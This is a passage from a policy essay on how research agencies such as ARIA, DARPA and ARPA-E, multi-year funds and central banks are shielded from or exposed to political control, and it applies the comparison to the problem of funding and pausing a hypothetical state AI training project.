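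The yearly limit fits poorly with ARIA's main freedom, which is to stop projects that are going badly. If a programme director ends a large project in February, ARIA has a few weeks to find another use for the money before it may lose it. ARIA says it does not try to spend up to its limit, and in 2025–26 it spent £152.3 million of a possible £183.9 million. An agency whose ministers wanted an excuse to cut it would have to be more careful about underspending.

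ARIA's contracts give it some protection that the Act does not. At the end of March 2026 it had research agreements worth £514.1 million. It had spent £145 million on research in the previous two years, so it probably had roughly £370 million still to pay, far more than one year's grant. If a government cut the grant sharply, ARIA would have to break agreements with some of its 200 or more research teams, and the universities and firms that employ them would complain. This makes it harder to end the work suddenly, whether or not there is a good reason to.

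### A new department, a lost chair and the Lords

In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT and divided its work among three departments, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026). ARIA now answers to an enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, its third sponsor since Parliament passed the Act. This needed no change in the law, because the Act gives its powers to "the Secretary of State" without naming a department. But ARIA's framework agreement was with DSIT, so ARIA has to rely on the new department to honour it. A former ministerial adviser quoted in Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’* (2026) thought the closure showed that the government wanted a "fresh start" on science funding.

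Weeks later the new government also got the chance to choose ARIA's chair. Matt Clifford had held the post from the beginning, and his second term ran to August 2030. On 2 September he announced that he was joining Anthropic, an AI company, and he planned to keep the ARIA post. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, objected in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) that the two jobs clearly conflicted. Clifford resigned on 6 September.

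Chris McDonald (2026), the science minister, replied that department officials had known of Clifford's plans since 31 July and had agreed safeguards with him in August, such as staying out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic. After Clifford resigned, McDonald let him stay until 6 November, under stricter terms, while the department looked for a successor. During that time, ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight and could not agree any partnership with Anthropic.

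These terms were sensible and lasted only two months. But a department decided whom ARIA could not work with, and it did not have to use section 5 because the chair needed the minister's permission to stay. Kathleen Fisher, the former DARPA official who became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026, told the House of Lords science committee on 8 September that ARIA had played no part in the decision about Clifford's two jobs.

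The peers were more interested in where ARIA's money goes. ARIA pays "activation partners", including investors and engineering firms, to help turn its research into companies and products. Paul Drayson, a former science minister, asked why most of them were American. Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026) reported his fear that they would become "acquisition partners" who would pass ARIA's best inventions to foreign investors. Fisher replied that the partners had to set up British operations and spend all the money in Britain, and that a young company's survival mattered more than where its investment came from.

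Both could find support in the Act, which requires ARIA to have regard to the benefit of the United Kingdom but also allows it to fund activities abroad. About 15% of the research money ARIA awarded in 2025–26 went overseas.

On 22 September, two weeks after the hearing, ARIA's *Building on what works and going further* (2026) announced five more activation partners. One was Open Athena (2026), which had spent two years working with American researchers and was just opening a London office. ARIA had launched the competition in April and may have chosen the winners before the hearing, so the announcement was not necessarily an act of defiance. In either case, ARIA was free to go ahead, because peers can question it but cannot instruct it.

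Ministers had already declined to intervene. In June Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Advanced Research and Invention Agency*, answered a parliamentary question about foreign funding by pointing out that ARIA was meant to decide independently and that over 80% of its money went to teams in the UK. At the time he belonged to the government that had raised ARIA's budget. Burnham's ministers have not yet faced an ARIA decision that embarrasses them, and no minister has publicly tried to force ARIA to start or stop a programme, so the Act's central protection is untested.

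### Why DARPA can choose its own projects

The US defence secretary created DARPA in February 1958, four months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The secretary appoints its director without a Senate vote and can dismiss the director at will. Congress funds DARPA each year as part of the defence budget. DARPA has no ten-year guarantee, and no law bars its superiors from giving it instructions.

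Politicians have used these powers. DARPA was founded largely to run space projects, but lost most of them to NASA and the armed services within about two years (Sharon Weinberger, *The Imagineers of War*, 2017). In 1969 Congress barred the Defense Department from funding research without a direct link to a military purpose. In 1990, when the White House opposed government support for particular industries, the department removed DARPA's director, Craig Fields, after the agency had invested $4 million in a small chip company.

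Still, DARPA's staff decide day to day what to fund. The agency has a couple of hundred employees, about a hundred of whom are programme managers. Each manager designs a research programme, chooses the teams and supervises the work. Managers stay for three to five years, so concern for a career at the agency gives them less reason to avoid risky projects, and new managers have no old programmes to defend. But each programme depends heavily on one person. ARIA, which copied the arrangement, had to pause work on one programme in 2025–26 because the programme's director was on extended leave.

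DARPA's managers also work without conventional peer review, in which a panel of scientists scores proposals and the agency funds those with the highest scores. They take expert advice but need not follow it. Panels tend to reject ideas that divide them, whereas a manager can back an idea that one expert loves and another thinks absurd. In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (2018), Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney tested whether staff back such ideas at ARPA-E, an energy research agency that Congress modelled on DARPA. They compared reviewers' scores with the staff's choices and found that staff favoured proposals on which reviewers disagreed, especially when at least one reviewer was enthusiastic.

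None of this would matter if the Defense Department wanted to run DARPA itself, but it has mostly chosen not to. The armed forces have benefited from DARPA's successes, such as stealth aircraft, and its budget of around $4 billion is about 0.5 per cent of the department's. Successive defence secretaries have therefore had good reason to protect it and little reason to interfere. Congress is also usually more willing to fund research as defence than as science.

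Like DARPA, ARIA has a small staff (86 people at the end of March 2026) and powerful programme directors, but it has no patron comparable to DARPA's. Its sponsoring department does not use its inventions, and the ministers in charge of it keep changing. Fisher told the Lords that, unlike DARPA, ARIA "still has to prove its existence".

### How politicians ended two DARPA projects in 2003

DARPA's protection failed quickly when two of its projects became notorious. Both belonged to an office that DARPA set up after the attacks of 11 September 2001, headed by John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had been President Reagan's national security adviser. He was a poor choice to reassure Congress because a jury had convicted him of lying to it about secret arms sales to Iran, though an appeal court overturned the verdict.

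The larger project, Total Information Awareness, was meant to find terrorists by searching for patterns in huge collections of data, potentially including Americans' travel, financial and medical records. Newspapers began covering it in November 2002. In February 2003 Congress restricted its funding and demanded a report within 90 days. DARPA delivered the report in May and renamed the project Terrorism Information Awareness. Congress still prohibited spending on the project and closed Poindexter's office at the end of September, less than eleven months after the first headlines. Jeffrey Seifert of the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, described this sequence in *Data Mining and Homeland Security*.

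The smaller project, the Policy Analysis Market, would have let traders bet on political and military events in the Middle East, in the hope that the prices would forecast them better than intelligence analysts did. Sample bets on its website included an assassination and a missile attack. On 28 July 2003 two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, denounced it at a press conference as a market in terrorism. The next day the deputy defense secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, told a Senate committee that the department was ending it. Poindexter left in August.

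This second decision was far from clearly right. Robin Hanson, an economist who helped design the market, later studied the press coverage and found that better-informed articles were more favorable to the project. He was hardly a neutral judge, but plainly nobody in the Defense Department weighed the evidence overnight. As in Maskin and Tirole's model, officials who depended on public approval made the popular choice.

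DARPA itself came through almost unharmed, which suggests that a patron can protect an agency by giving up a project. Its director, Tony Tether, stayed until 2009, and Congress let a few of Poindexter's projects, including work on machine translation, continue elsewhere in the agency.

Some of the work also continued in greater secrecy. The law that ended Total Information Awareness and closed the office that ran it made an exception for certain counterterrorism tools, with the details in a classified annex. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *TIA Lives On* that parts of the project had moved to a research office at the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service, under the names Basketball and Topsail.

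### How agencies stop their own projects

The 2003 cancellations came from outside the agency and had little to do with technical results. Agencies modeled on DARPA also end projects themselves, much more quietly, and their freedom to do so is one of the main arguments for limiting political control over them.

*Know When to Fold 'Em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) describes the practice at ARPA-E, where agreements with research teams contain technical milestones and staff review progress every quarter. Using the agency's internal records, Goldstein and Kearney found that staff often changed a project's milestones, budget or end date after the award. Staff cut back or ended projects that were falling behind and gave more time or money to others. The study covers one agency and cannot establish whether the abandoned projects would have recovered. But ARPA-E's staff treated an award as a decision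 they could revisit, whereas an ordinary research grant usually runs to its end unless something goes badly wrong.

ARIA works in a similar way. It now reviews every programme once a year, and it lists overly passive management of its portfolio among its main strategic risks. In 2025–26 it doubled its investment in a programme on cheaper AI hardware. It also changed direction in parts of Safeguarded AI, a programme on methods for making AI systems provably safe, because the field was moving fast.

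Such stops are possible because they are small. When ARPA-E drops one battery project, it can move the money to another, and neither the agency nor its minister has to admit that the whole programme was a mistake. The staff who decide also benefit, because they are judged on their portfolio. An agency with only one project would have no work left if it stopped that project.

### Do insulated agencies live longer?

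David Lewis found in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) that 62% of US federal agencies founded between 1946 and 1997 had been terminated by the end of that period. Agencies were more likely to be terminated when political opponents of their founders came to power, and section 8 of the ARIA Act is meant to resist this kind of electoral pressure.

In a later article, *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design* (2004), Lewis compared agencies that Congress had insulated from the president with those it had not. Insulation means features such as a location outside the cabinet departments, a board instead of a single head, and fixed terms. The insulated agencies lasted longer.

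Some of that difference may come from the politics behind the insulation. Legislators protect agencies they care about, and an agency with determined supporters in Congress would probably last longer under any design. Lewis's agencies also include regulators and many other bodies that are little like a research funder. His results make it likely that insulation helps, but they don't show how much.

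DARPA and ARPA-E both sit inside cabinet departments, and both have survived. President Trump's first administration proposed closing ARPA-E in every budget, but Congress refused each time and raised the agency's funding from $306 million in 2017 to $425 million in 2020. Support from members of both parties mattered more to ARPA-E than its position inside a department. ARIA's independence from its department would be little help if it lost political support, because the British government normally controls the House of Commons and has no separate Congress to block it.

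### A stop that ministers dislike

Independence from ministers works best for decisions that ministers do not much mind giving up. ARIA's staff can choose a strange project, let it fail and end it early, and ministers benefit because they can say they were not responsible. DARPA's customs have protected such decisions about as well as a statute would, and ARIA's Act adds a useful barrier against a minister who wants to interfere in particular grants.

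ARIA's legal protections might not keep a state AI project halted. Suppose a body with exactly ARIA's legal position ran such a project, and its chief executive stopped a training run over the government's objections. The minister could not dismiss her for being too cautious. That is a real protection, but he could direct her to resume on grounds of national security, a claim that would be especially easy to make about AI. He could also replace the chair, or withhold next year's grant until the board gave way. Or he could leave the agency's independence untouched and transfer its computers and staff to another department. The training run would then continue there, even though section 8 still protected the agency from dissolution.

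## Can research money be locked in beyond the next election?

A minister can effectively pressure an agency by withholding next year's grant, because the agency needs new money every year. Governments that wanted research to outlast them have tried to remove this yearly decision, either by committing money for several years at once or by moving it out of the budget altogether. ARIA's four-year budget is a weak version of this because it is only a plan. The United States, the Netherlands, Sweden and California have tried stronger versions, but in most of these cases a later government still gained control of the money or the people in charge of it.

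### Kinds of appropriation

An American agency commits an appropriation by signing a grant, contract or other document that obliges the government to pay. It must do this by the appropriation's deadline, and then has five more years to pay the bills.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, gets most of its money in annual appropriations, which it must commit within the fiscal year (1 October to 30 September) or lose. Congress gives the National Science Foundation and DARPA two years to commit their research money, so a manager who stops a project in September can often use the money elsewhere in October. The Energy Department's Office of Science gets "no-year" money, which stays available until the department spends it.

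All three arrangements still need a vote every year for new money. An advance appropriation avoids this by providing money now for a later year. Mandatory money is provided under a standing law without a yearly vote. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, which compares medical treatments, depends on such a law, which Congress extended for ten years in 2019.

The important difference between these types is who has to act to end a programme. With annual money, a majority in one chamber of Congress can end it by refusing to pass new funding, though Congress usually fills gaps with stopgap laws that continue last year's funding, so programmes rarely end by accident. Ending advance or mandatory funding early takes a new law, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a president who likes the programme can keep it funded with the support of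 34 senators.

| Type of money | How long it lasts | What cuts it off |
|---|---|---|
| Annual | One fiscal year | Congress does not vote new money |
| Multi-year | A fixed period, often two years | Congress does not vote new money |
| No-year | Until the agency has spent it | A law taking back the balance, or no new money once it runs out |
| Advance | Starts in a later year | A new law |
| Mandatory | As long as the standing law | A new law, or the end of the old one |
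| Bonds approved by voters | Until the state has spent the proceeds | Usually another popular vote |
| Endowment | As long as the capital | A change to the foundation's rules or its board |

### How governments take money back

Congress can cancel money it has already appropriated by passing a law, which is called a rescission. The president can also request one by sending Congress a "special message" under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. He may withhold the money for up to 45 days while Congress considers the request, but must release it if Congress does not agree. A bill approving the request needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes.

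In July 2025 Congress approved a request of this kind for about $9 billion, mostly foreign aid. This included $1.1 billion from the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which distributed federal money to public radio and television stations. Since the 1970s Congress had approved the corporation's funding two years ahead to keep politicians from punishing broadcasters for programmes they disliked. Fifty-one votes in the Senate were enough to remove two years of funding at once, and within weeks the corporation announced that it would close.

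In a "pocket rescission", the president asks Congress to cancel funding so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before the 45 days for considering the request are over, so he does not need Congress's consent. The Trump administration used this method to cancel more than $4 billion in foreign aid in 2025, and on 25 September 2026, five days before the fiscal year ended, it tried to cancel another $810 million. PBS News' *Trump administration uses rare authority to claw back nearly $1B in spending* (2026) reported that most of the second sum was for programmes serving refugees and unaccompanied migrant children.

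The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, considers the practice illegal. GAO argued in *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) that the president may withhold money temporarily but may not force it to expire. The White House replies that the 1974 law does not expressly forbid the practice. Roll Call noted in *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026) that the opinion is unlikely to have any practical effect unless GAO takes the administration to court. The Supreme Court let the 2025 cancellation go ahead because the law probably did not allow the lawsuit that challenged it, though the justices said this was not a final ruling.

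A pocket rescission works only on money that is about to expire. A president can delay spending no-year money, which has no expiration date, for as long as he is in office, but the delay does not make it lapse, and his successor can spend it.

### Project BioShield

After the anthrax letters of 2001, the US government wanted companies to develop drugs and vaccines against biological, chemical and nuclear attacks. It would be almost the only customer, and companies feared that it would lose interest before their products were ready. Congress therefore gave Project BioShield an advance appropriation of $5.593 billion in the 2004 budget to buy such products over ten years. The health department could sign a contract to buy a product up to eight years before delivery, a limit that Congress later raised to ten.

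Congress took back or diverted $2.291 billion, or 41%, of Project BioShield's roughly $5.6 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* (2014). It rescinded only $25 million, all in the first two years. From 2009 to 2013, it used its yearly spending laws to move the other $2.266 billion to different uses. The Department of Health and Human Services signed contracts for the remaining $3.3 billion.

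The diversions were less damaging than they look from the total. About $1.8 billion went to an office that helps companies develop the same kinds of products at an earlier stage. Another $304 million paid for basic research on infectious diseases, and $137 million for preparations against pandemic influenza. The health department had also been slow to use the fund, committing an average of $330 million a year when Congress had planned for $560 million. The large unspent balance made it easy for Congress to pay for related work without finding new money. The Congressional Research Service warned that a longer advance appropriation makes such transfers more likely.

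The fund also made it easier to stop a failing project. The department's first and largest contract, in November 2004, promised VaxGen $879 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen missed a milestone, and the department cancelled the contract in December 2006. The company kept about $2 million, and the rest was still available for other purchases. Over several years, the department spent $700 million on an existing anthrax vaccine, including orders it had placed before the cancellation. An annual appropriation for the VaxGen contract would have expired by the time the department cancelled it.

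When the fund ran out, Congress went back to approving money each year, starting with $255 million for 2014. Companies protested that this would make investors harder to persuade, but the Congressional Research Service noted that the Defense Department and NASA manage complicated multiyear purchases with annual appropriations.

### The disputes over withheld research money

Congress took money from BioShield by passing laws. In 2025 and 2026 the executive found ways to hold back research money without any law.

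Early in 2025 NIH began cancelling grants to comply with presidential orders against funding work on diversity and gender. The health department also stopped publishing notices of the meetings at which scientists review new applications, and NIH could not award most new grants without these meetings. GAO concluded in *Department of Health and Human Services* (2025) that NIH had broken the Impoundment Control Act, because the president had not sent Congress the required special message. From February to June, NIH committed about $8 billion less than in the same months of 2024, and it ended more than 1,800 grants, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump violated law by canceling NIH grants, government watchdog says*.

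Grant holders had limited success in court. A federal judge in Massachusetts found the cancellations "arbitrary and capricious", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration broke law by halting $8B in NIH funding, GAO finds*. But in August 2025 the Supreme Court allowed the government to stop paying while the case continued, because grant holders probably had to sue for the money in a different court, which hears financial claims against the government.

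NIH still committed its whole budget by the end of the fiscal year in both 2025 and 2026. The Association of American Medical Colleges' *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) shows that it did so by funding fewer grants and spending more on grants paid in full at the start instead of year by year. The number of grants fell from about 64,000 in 2024 to 58,500 in 2025 and 56,600 in 2026. For new research projects paid in full at the start, NIH committed $964 million in 2024 and $2.1 billion in 2025, much of it in the last three months.

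Suppose an agency has $2 million for new projects, and each project costs $500,000 a year for four years. It can start four projects if it pays yearly, but only one if it pays up front. The scientist who wins that one grant no longer depends on the next three budgets, but three others get nothing that year. The gap closes later, because projects the agency has already paid for leave more room in future budgets. Congress limited up-front funding in its 2026 spending law, and NIH committed $1.9 billion this way that year.

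Other agencies have withheld money by different means. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a small funder of research on medical care, awarded fewer grants after the health department dismissed the staff who administered them. An agency can lawfully spend late if it is trying to spend and something gets in the way, but GAO ruled in *Department of Health and Human Services* (October 2026) that this was not such a delay. GAO explained that Congress had given the agency a lump sum, which let officials choose which research to support but not whether to spend the money.

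Voting money years ahead does not stop officials from withholding it. In 2021 Congress provided money for energy improvements in schools for each year from 2022 to 2025. The Energy Department withheld the 2025 instalment for policy reasons, which GAO's *Department of Energy* (2025) also found unlawful. The programme did not need a yearly vote in Congress, but it still needed officials to sign the grants.

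### Natcast's ten-year contract

The Biden administration tried to solve this problem for semiconductor research with a contract that obliged its successors to pay. In the CHIPS Act of 2022, Congress provided $50 billion for the American chip industry, including $11 billion for research. It made $5 billion of the research money available immediately and spread the rest over the next four years (*The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022*). The law required the Commerce Department to establish a National Semiconductor Technology Center, where companies and universities could share expensive equipment. The department arranged for a new non-profit, Natcast, to run it.

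Natcast's founders had in mind Imec, a Belgian research centre that was funded entirely by government when it began in 1984 and got 75% of its budget from industry by 2024. *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* (Zhang, 2025) quotes a former adviser as saying that independence was partly meant to keep Natcast "separated from the vagaries of annual government funding".

On 16 January 2025, four days before Donald Trump took office, the Department of Commerce signed a ten-year agreement with Natcast. The department had to make payments every year and whenever Natcast reached certain milestones. The government can normally end its contracts whenever it likes, a right called termination for convenience, but it could end this agreement only for certain reasons and under certain procedures. The department put the award at up to $6.3 billion, and earlier agreements brought the total to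 $7.4 billion.

The agreement lasted seven months. In August 2025 the new commerce secretary, Lutnick (2025), wrote to Natcast's chief executive that it was void. He argued that the Biden administration had broken an older law that forbids agencies to set up a corporation to act as an agency without specific authorisation from Congress. If the contract had never been valid, its limits on termination did not apply. The Justice Department supported him in a formal opinion, but acknowledged that it had informally told the previous administration that the plan was lawful. Natcast laid off its staff and closed in September, long before a court could have settled the question.

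Lutnick also complained that the agreement was an attempt "to tie future administrations' hands". It was, and his objection had some force, because an outgoing government had committed billions of dollars in its last week to a body whose executives were, by his account, mostly that government's former officials and advisers. The people who designed Natcast disagreed about how much control the department should have. Some thought it had too little, while a former board member thought its veto over every Natcast programme gave it too much.

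The department also ended or stopped paying contracts that had no special protection. It had promised $285 million to another non-profit, the Semiconductor Research Corporation, for an institute on computer models of chip factories, but terminated that award for convenience in December 2025. A third organisation was developing ways to package chips, and the department stopped paying it for milestones completed from May 2025 onwards. The organisation stopped work in February 2026.

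By July 2026 the department had cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion and had spent about 5% of the $11 billion, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026). Most of the money spent went to 65 projects in the department's own laboratories, and the department plans to continue those projects. Cancelling Natcast led to $64.1 million in closing expenses and the loss of at least two years of planning.

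The department kept the money, because only Congress could take it back. The department has since committed $900 million to three companies in return for shares, and plans to put about $2 billion into quantum computing on similar terms. GAO found that the department's published information did not explain how these awards served the research programmes that Congress had required. Former officials, speaking anonymously, told Zhang that the department wanted projects with results before the end of Trump's term. If they are right, money that Congress set aside to serve the industry for decades is now paying for the quick results that electoral pressure favours.

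### Money outside the yearly budget

Some governments have put research money in separate funds, where it is less exposed to yearly budget negotiations. How well this works depends on who owns the fund.

The Dutch National Growth Fund still belonged to the state. In 2020 Mark Rutte's government promised €20 billion over five years for research, innovation and other investments that would raise long-term growth. The cabinet chose projects on the advice of a committee of outside experts. After three rounds the fund had promised roughly €11 billion to projects. Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom then won the most seats in the November 2023 election. In May 2024 it agreed on a programme for government with three other parties that dropped the two remaining rounds, saving €6.8 billion, but left most existing projects alone.

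The Dutch coalition, like the American Congress with BioShield, took money that had no recipient yet. Projects under way had the same kind of protection as ARIA's, because cancelling them would have meant breaking agreements, whereas nobody could yet say which projects a future round would have supported. So a government that wants its research money to outlast it does better to sign agreements quickly than to announce a large total, although the NIH and Natcast cases show that a determined executive can break agreements too.

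Sweden moved the money out of the state. In the 1980s, Social Democratic governments created wage-earner funds, which used company profits to buy shares on behalf of employees. Carl Bildt's centre-right government abolished them and in 1994 used much of the money to endow independent research foundations. The largest, the Foundation for Strategic Research, received 6 billion kronor. The foundations were separate legal bodies with their own capital, and Bildt's government wanted them to be out of reach if the Social Democrats returned to power.

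The Social Democrats won the election that September. They left the capital in place, which would have been legally difficult to take back, but changed the rules so that the government could appoint and dismiss the foundations' board members. They also cut the state's ordinary research budget and expected the foundations to make up some of the difference. Both steps needed only an ordinary parliamentary majority. The foundations still pay for Swedish research more than 30 years later, but a donor cannot prevent a government from cutting its own research budget in response to a foundation's spending.

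California's stem cell agency had the strongest protection of these cases, because the voters created it. In November 2004, Californians responded to President George W. Bush's 2001 restrictions on federal funding for research on stem cells from human embryos by approving Proposition 71. It put a right to do such research into the state constitution, created the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine and allowed the state to borrow $3 billion to fund it. The state legislature could not amend the accompanying law for three years. After that it needed 70% of both houses, and could make only changes that helped the agency do its work.

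No governor or legislature stopped the agency. Opponents' lawsuits delayed it by keeping the state from selling its bonds normally until 2007, but loans and gifts funded the agency until the courts rejected the challenge. In 2020 voters approved another $5.5 billion, with 51% in favour. Borrowing made this protection expensive, since interest was expected to roughly double the cost of the original $3 billion.

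The protection also made the agency's faults hard to correct. Its board had 29 members, many of them from universities and hospitals that wanted its grants. They could not vote on their own institutions' applications, but about 90% of the money still went to institutions with a connection to the board, according to David Jensen, a journalist who followed the agency for years. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, recommended that most board members have no stake in its grants. The board did not restructure itself, but it agreed that members from grant-seeking institutions would stop voting on grants. By then the agency had lost much of its original purpose, since President Obama had relaxed the federal restrictions in 2009. On a yearly budget, it would have had to explain to legislators why it should continue, but it still had most of its bond money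 to spend.

Central banks are harder still to starve, because they live on income of their own.

### What expiring money does to spending

Annual budgets affect how agencies spend as well as how long programmes last. An agency does not know in October what it will need by the following summer, so it holds some money back for emergencies. If no emergency comes, it has a surplus in September and will lose whatever it does not commit, which gives it a reason to buy things worth less than they cost.

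Liebman and Mahoney (2017) studied purchases by the US federal government in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* Their data covered $2.6 trillion of contracts from 2004 to 2009, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Expiring Budgets and Spending Sprees*. Spending in the last week of the fiscal year was 4.9 times the average for the other weeks, so agencies committed nearly 9% of the year's total in that week, compared with about 2% if spending had been even.

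A rush is not necessarily wasteful, so Liebman and Mahoney also looked at the quality of what agencies bought, using official ratings of government information technology projects worth $130 billion. In their 2013 draft, projects from the last week of the year were 2.2 to 5.6 times more likely to have a rating below the middle of the scale.

The Justice Department was the only federal agency that could carry unused money for information technology into a later year. Its spending on such projects did not jump in the last week of the fiscal year, and their quality did not fall. In Liebman and Mahoney's model, letting agencies carry money over raises the public value of spending by up to 13%, and more limited carryover achieves much of that gain.

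The evidence for letting agencies carry money over is weaker than the evidence for the September rush, because it comes from one department that may differ from others. The study also did not cover research grants, which scientists usually review over many months. Still, research agencies have the same incentive to spend money before it expires. AAMC found that NIH made almost 7,700 new or renewed competitive awards in the last three months of fiscal 2025. Reviewers and officials had less time for each award, though this does not show that the awards were poor.

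### Paying for a pause

A rush to commit money would be much more dangerous in a state AI project. Suppose a project has $4 billion in annual money for a large training run due to start in July. The model's predecessor fails a safety test at the end of June, and investigators need five months to find out why. If the project waits, the $4 billion expires on 30 September and its managers have to ask Congress for it again, perhaps after an election. The public loses nothing, because the Treasury keeps the money, but the project loses its funding. Its managers therefore have a reason to dispute the test or to start the run in September, before the investigators have finished. They could also sign a contract for the computing time before the deadline, which would save the money but make the run more expensive to cancel later.

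If the money does not expire, the managers still have the $4 billion in December and have lost only time. VaxGen's contract is a modest precedent, because the health department could cancel it and keep the money.

A halted project also has to keep paying its staff. Otherwise, companies would quickly hire the people who can train frontier models, and the project would lose the engineers who could explain why the model failed. Managers could then argue, with some justification, that even a short pause would destroy the project. Keeping the staff would be affordable: if the project employs 2,000 people at an average cost of $500,000 a year, six months of pay comes to $500 million, an eighth of the cost of the training run. Congress could set this money aside in advance for use only during a halt.

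But Congress may take money that sits unspent. It took most of the money it diverted from BioShield after the health department had spent more slowly than planned, and a paused AI project would hold a far larger idle balance. Managers who expected to lose that balance would still hurry. Congress could reduce this fear by suspending the appropriation's deadline during a halt, though a later Congress could change that as well.

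Like any guaranteed funding, money that doesn't expire also has the drawback of making a project harder to stop. Suppose the project spends $10 billion a year and holds $40 billion in no-year money. If a majority in the House of Representatives thought the project was dangerous and refused to approve more money, training could still continue for four years. To stop it sooner, Congress would have to pass a law over a probable veto. Under annual appropriations, the same majority could end the project's funding within a year by doing nothing.

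Locked-in money does much less to restrain a president who wants to stop research. In 2025 the Trump administration halted research funded through annual appropriations, advance appropriations and a ten-year contract, and it often stopped paying long before anyone could get a ruling. A president worried about an AI model could halt a training run at least as quickly, whatever the terms of the appropriation. The more worrying case is a president who wants to continue when Congress wants to stop, because a large reserve would remove Congress's best means of forcing a pause.

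It is therefore safer to fund the parts of a state AI project differently. Money for salaries, security and safety research could last for years, since the project can keep it during a halt with little harm. Money for training the next model should need a new vote, with a deadline that pauses during a halt.

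## What makes a central bank able to defy a government?

Central banks fund themselves from their own income. They issue a country's currency and, in most rich democracies, set the interest rate that affects the cost of mortgages and business loans. Raising the rate leads people to borrow and spend less, which slows price rises, but often only after a year or more in which some people lose their jobs. Keeping prices stable will therefore sometimes be "highly unpopular" (Money and Banking, *A Primer on Central Bank Independence*, 2015).

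In September 2026 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised interest rates seven weeks before congressional elections, although the president wanted them lower. Neither ARIA nor DARPA has had to defy its government on an issue that matters as much to voters.

### The parts of independence

*How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (Debelle and Fischer, 1994) splits independence into two kinds. A central bank has goal independence if it can choose its aims, such as putting jobs ahead of prices. It has instrument independence if it can decide how to reach an aim that someone else has set. The Bank of England has only instrument independence, since the chancellor sets its inflation target. New Zealand's Reserve Bank also had only instrument independence, because its contract with the government spelled out its goals. The Federal Reserve (the Fed) has some of both. Congress told it to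 pursue stable prices and maximum employment, but the Fed decided in 2012 that stable prices meant 2% inflation.

Debelle and Fischer recommended that central banks choose their policy instruments but not their goals. Debelle, by then deputy governor of Australia's central bank, defended this in *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*. He argued that in many areas of government, unelected officials carry out goals that politicians have set, so a central bank that does the same is not unusual.

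Long, staggered terms slow down a government that wants to fill a central bank with allies. The Fed's rate-setting committee has 12 votes. Seven belong to governors, whom the president nominates for 14-year terms, and one of those terms ends every two years. Heads of the regional reserve banks hold the other five, and the president does not choose them. A president who waited for terms to end would fill two of the 12 votes in four years, though governors often leave early.

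Britain relies on this much less. The Monetary Policy Committee has nine members, and under the 1998 law the chancellor appoints four of them from outside the Bank, according to the Bank of England. Those four serve three-year terms, so a chancellor could replace them all within one parliament. A Treasury official may attend and speak at the committee's meetings but cannot vote.

Fed governors also have removal protection, which has so far kept Lisa Cook in office despite President Trump's efforts to dismiss her since August 2025. New Zealand's 1989 framework instead made the governor personally answerable for missing the inflation target, so he could lose his job over high inflation but had no reason to fear losing it over high interest rates. Such a rule is fair only if everyone can see whether the target was met.

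The Fed gets most of its income from interest on the government bonds it holds. It pays its own costs and sends any surplus to the Treasury. When it began to make losses in 2022, it set them against future profits and kept operating without asking Congress for money.

Both central banks also publish how each member voted and the committee's reasons. In Britain the governor must write a public letter to the chancellor whenever inflation is more than one percentage point from the target. If ministers pressure the committee, outsiders can check any sudden change of mind against this record.

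### The overrides nobody has used

Governments often keep a formal power to override an independent central bank. A 1946 law let the British Treasury direct the Bank of England whenever it thought this necessary in the public interest, according to the Bank's legal history. Parliament kept a narrower power in section 19 of the Bank of England Act 1998 (*Part II Monetary Policy*, 1998). New Zealand included a broader one in section 12 of the *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1989*.

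| | Britain | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Treasury, after consulting the Bank's governor | The cabinet, on the finance minister's advice |
| What the order does | Gives the Bank directions on monetary policy | Replaces price stability with another economic objective |
| Condition | The public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it | No emergency needed |
| Publicity | The Treasury lays the order before Parliament | The government publishes the order |
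| Parliament's consent | Both Houses must approve within 28 days | Not needed |
| Time limit | Three months | Twelve months, renewable |

Parliament's check on the British power has a gap during elections. The 28 days for approving an order do not run while Parliament is dissolved, or while either House is away for more than four days. If the Treasury issued an order just after Parliament dissolved for an election, it could direct interest rates through the whole campaign without a parliamentary vote, subject only to the three-month limit.

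No government in either country has ever used its override, probably in large part because it would have to do so publicly, and investors would take a declaration of "extreme economic circumstances" as a signal to sell the currency. Governments can more easily influence a central bank that lacks goal independence by changing its goal, which doesn't require declaring an emergency. New Zealand's government and Reserve Bank widened the inflation target from 0–2% to 0–3% in 1996. In February 2021, with house prices rising rapidly, the government issued the *Reserve Bank of New Zealand (Replacement of Remit for Monetary Policy Committee)* (2021), which required the committee to consider the government's housing policy but still let it choose the interest rate.

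### Does independence lower inflation?

The best-known evidence comes from *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993), which scored the independence of central banks in 16 rich countries and compared the scores with average inflation from 1955 to 1988. West Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, averaged about 3% inflation a year. New Zealand and Spain, which had two of the least independent, averaged about 8%. Alesina and Summers found little sign that independence affected growth or unemployment.

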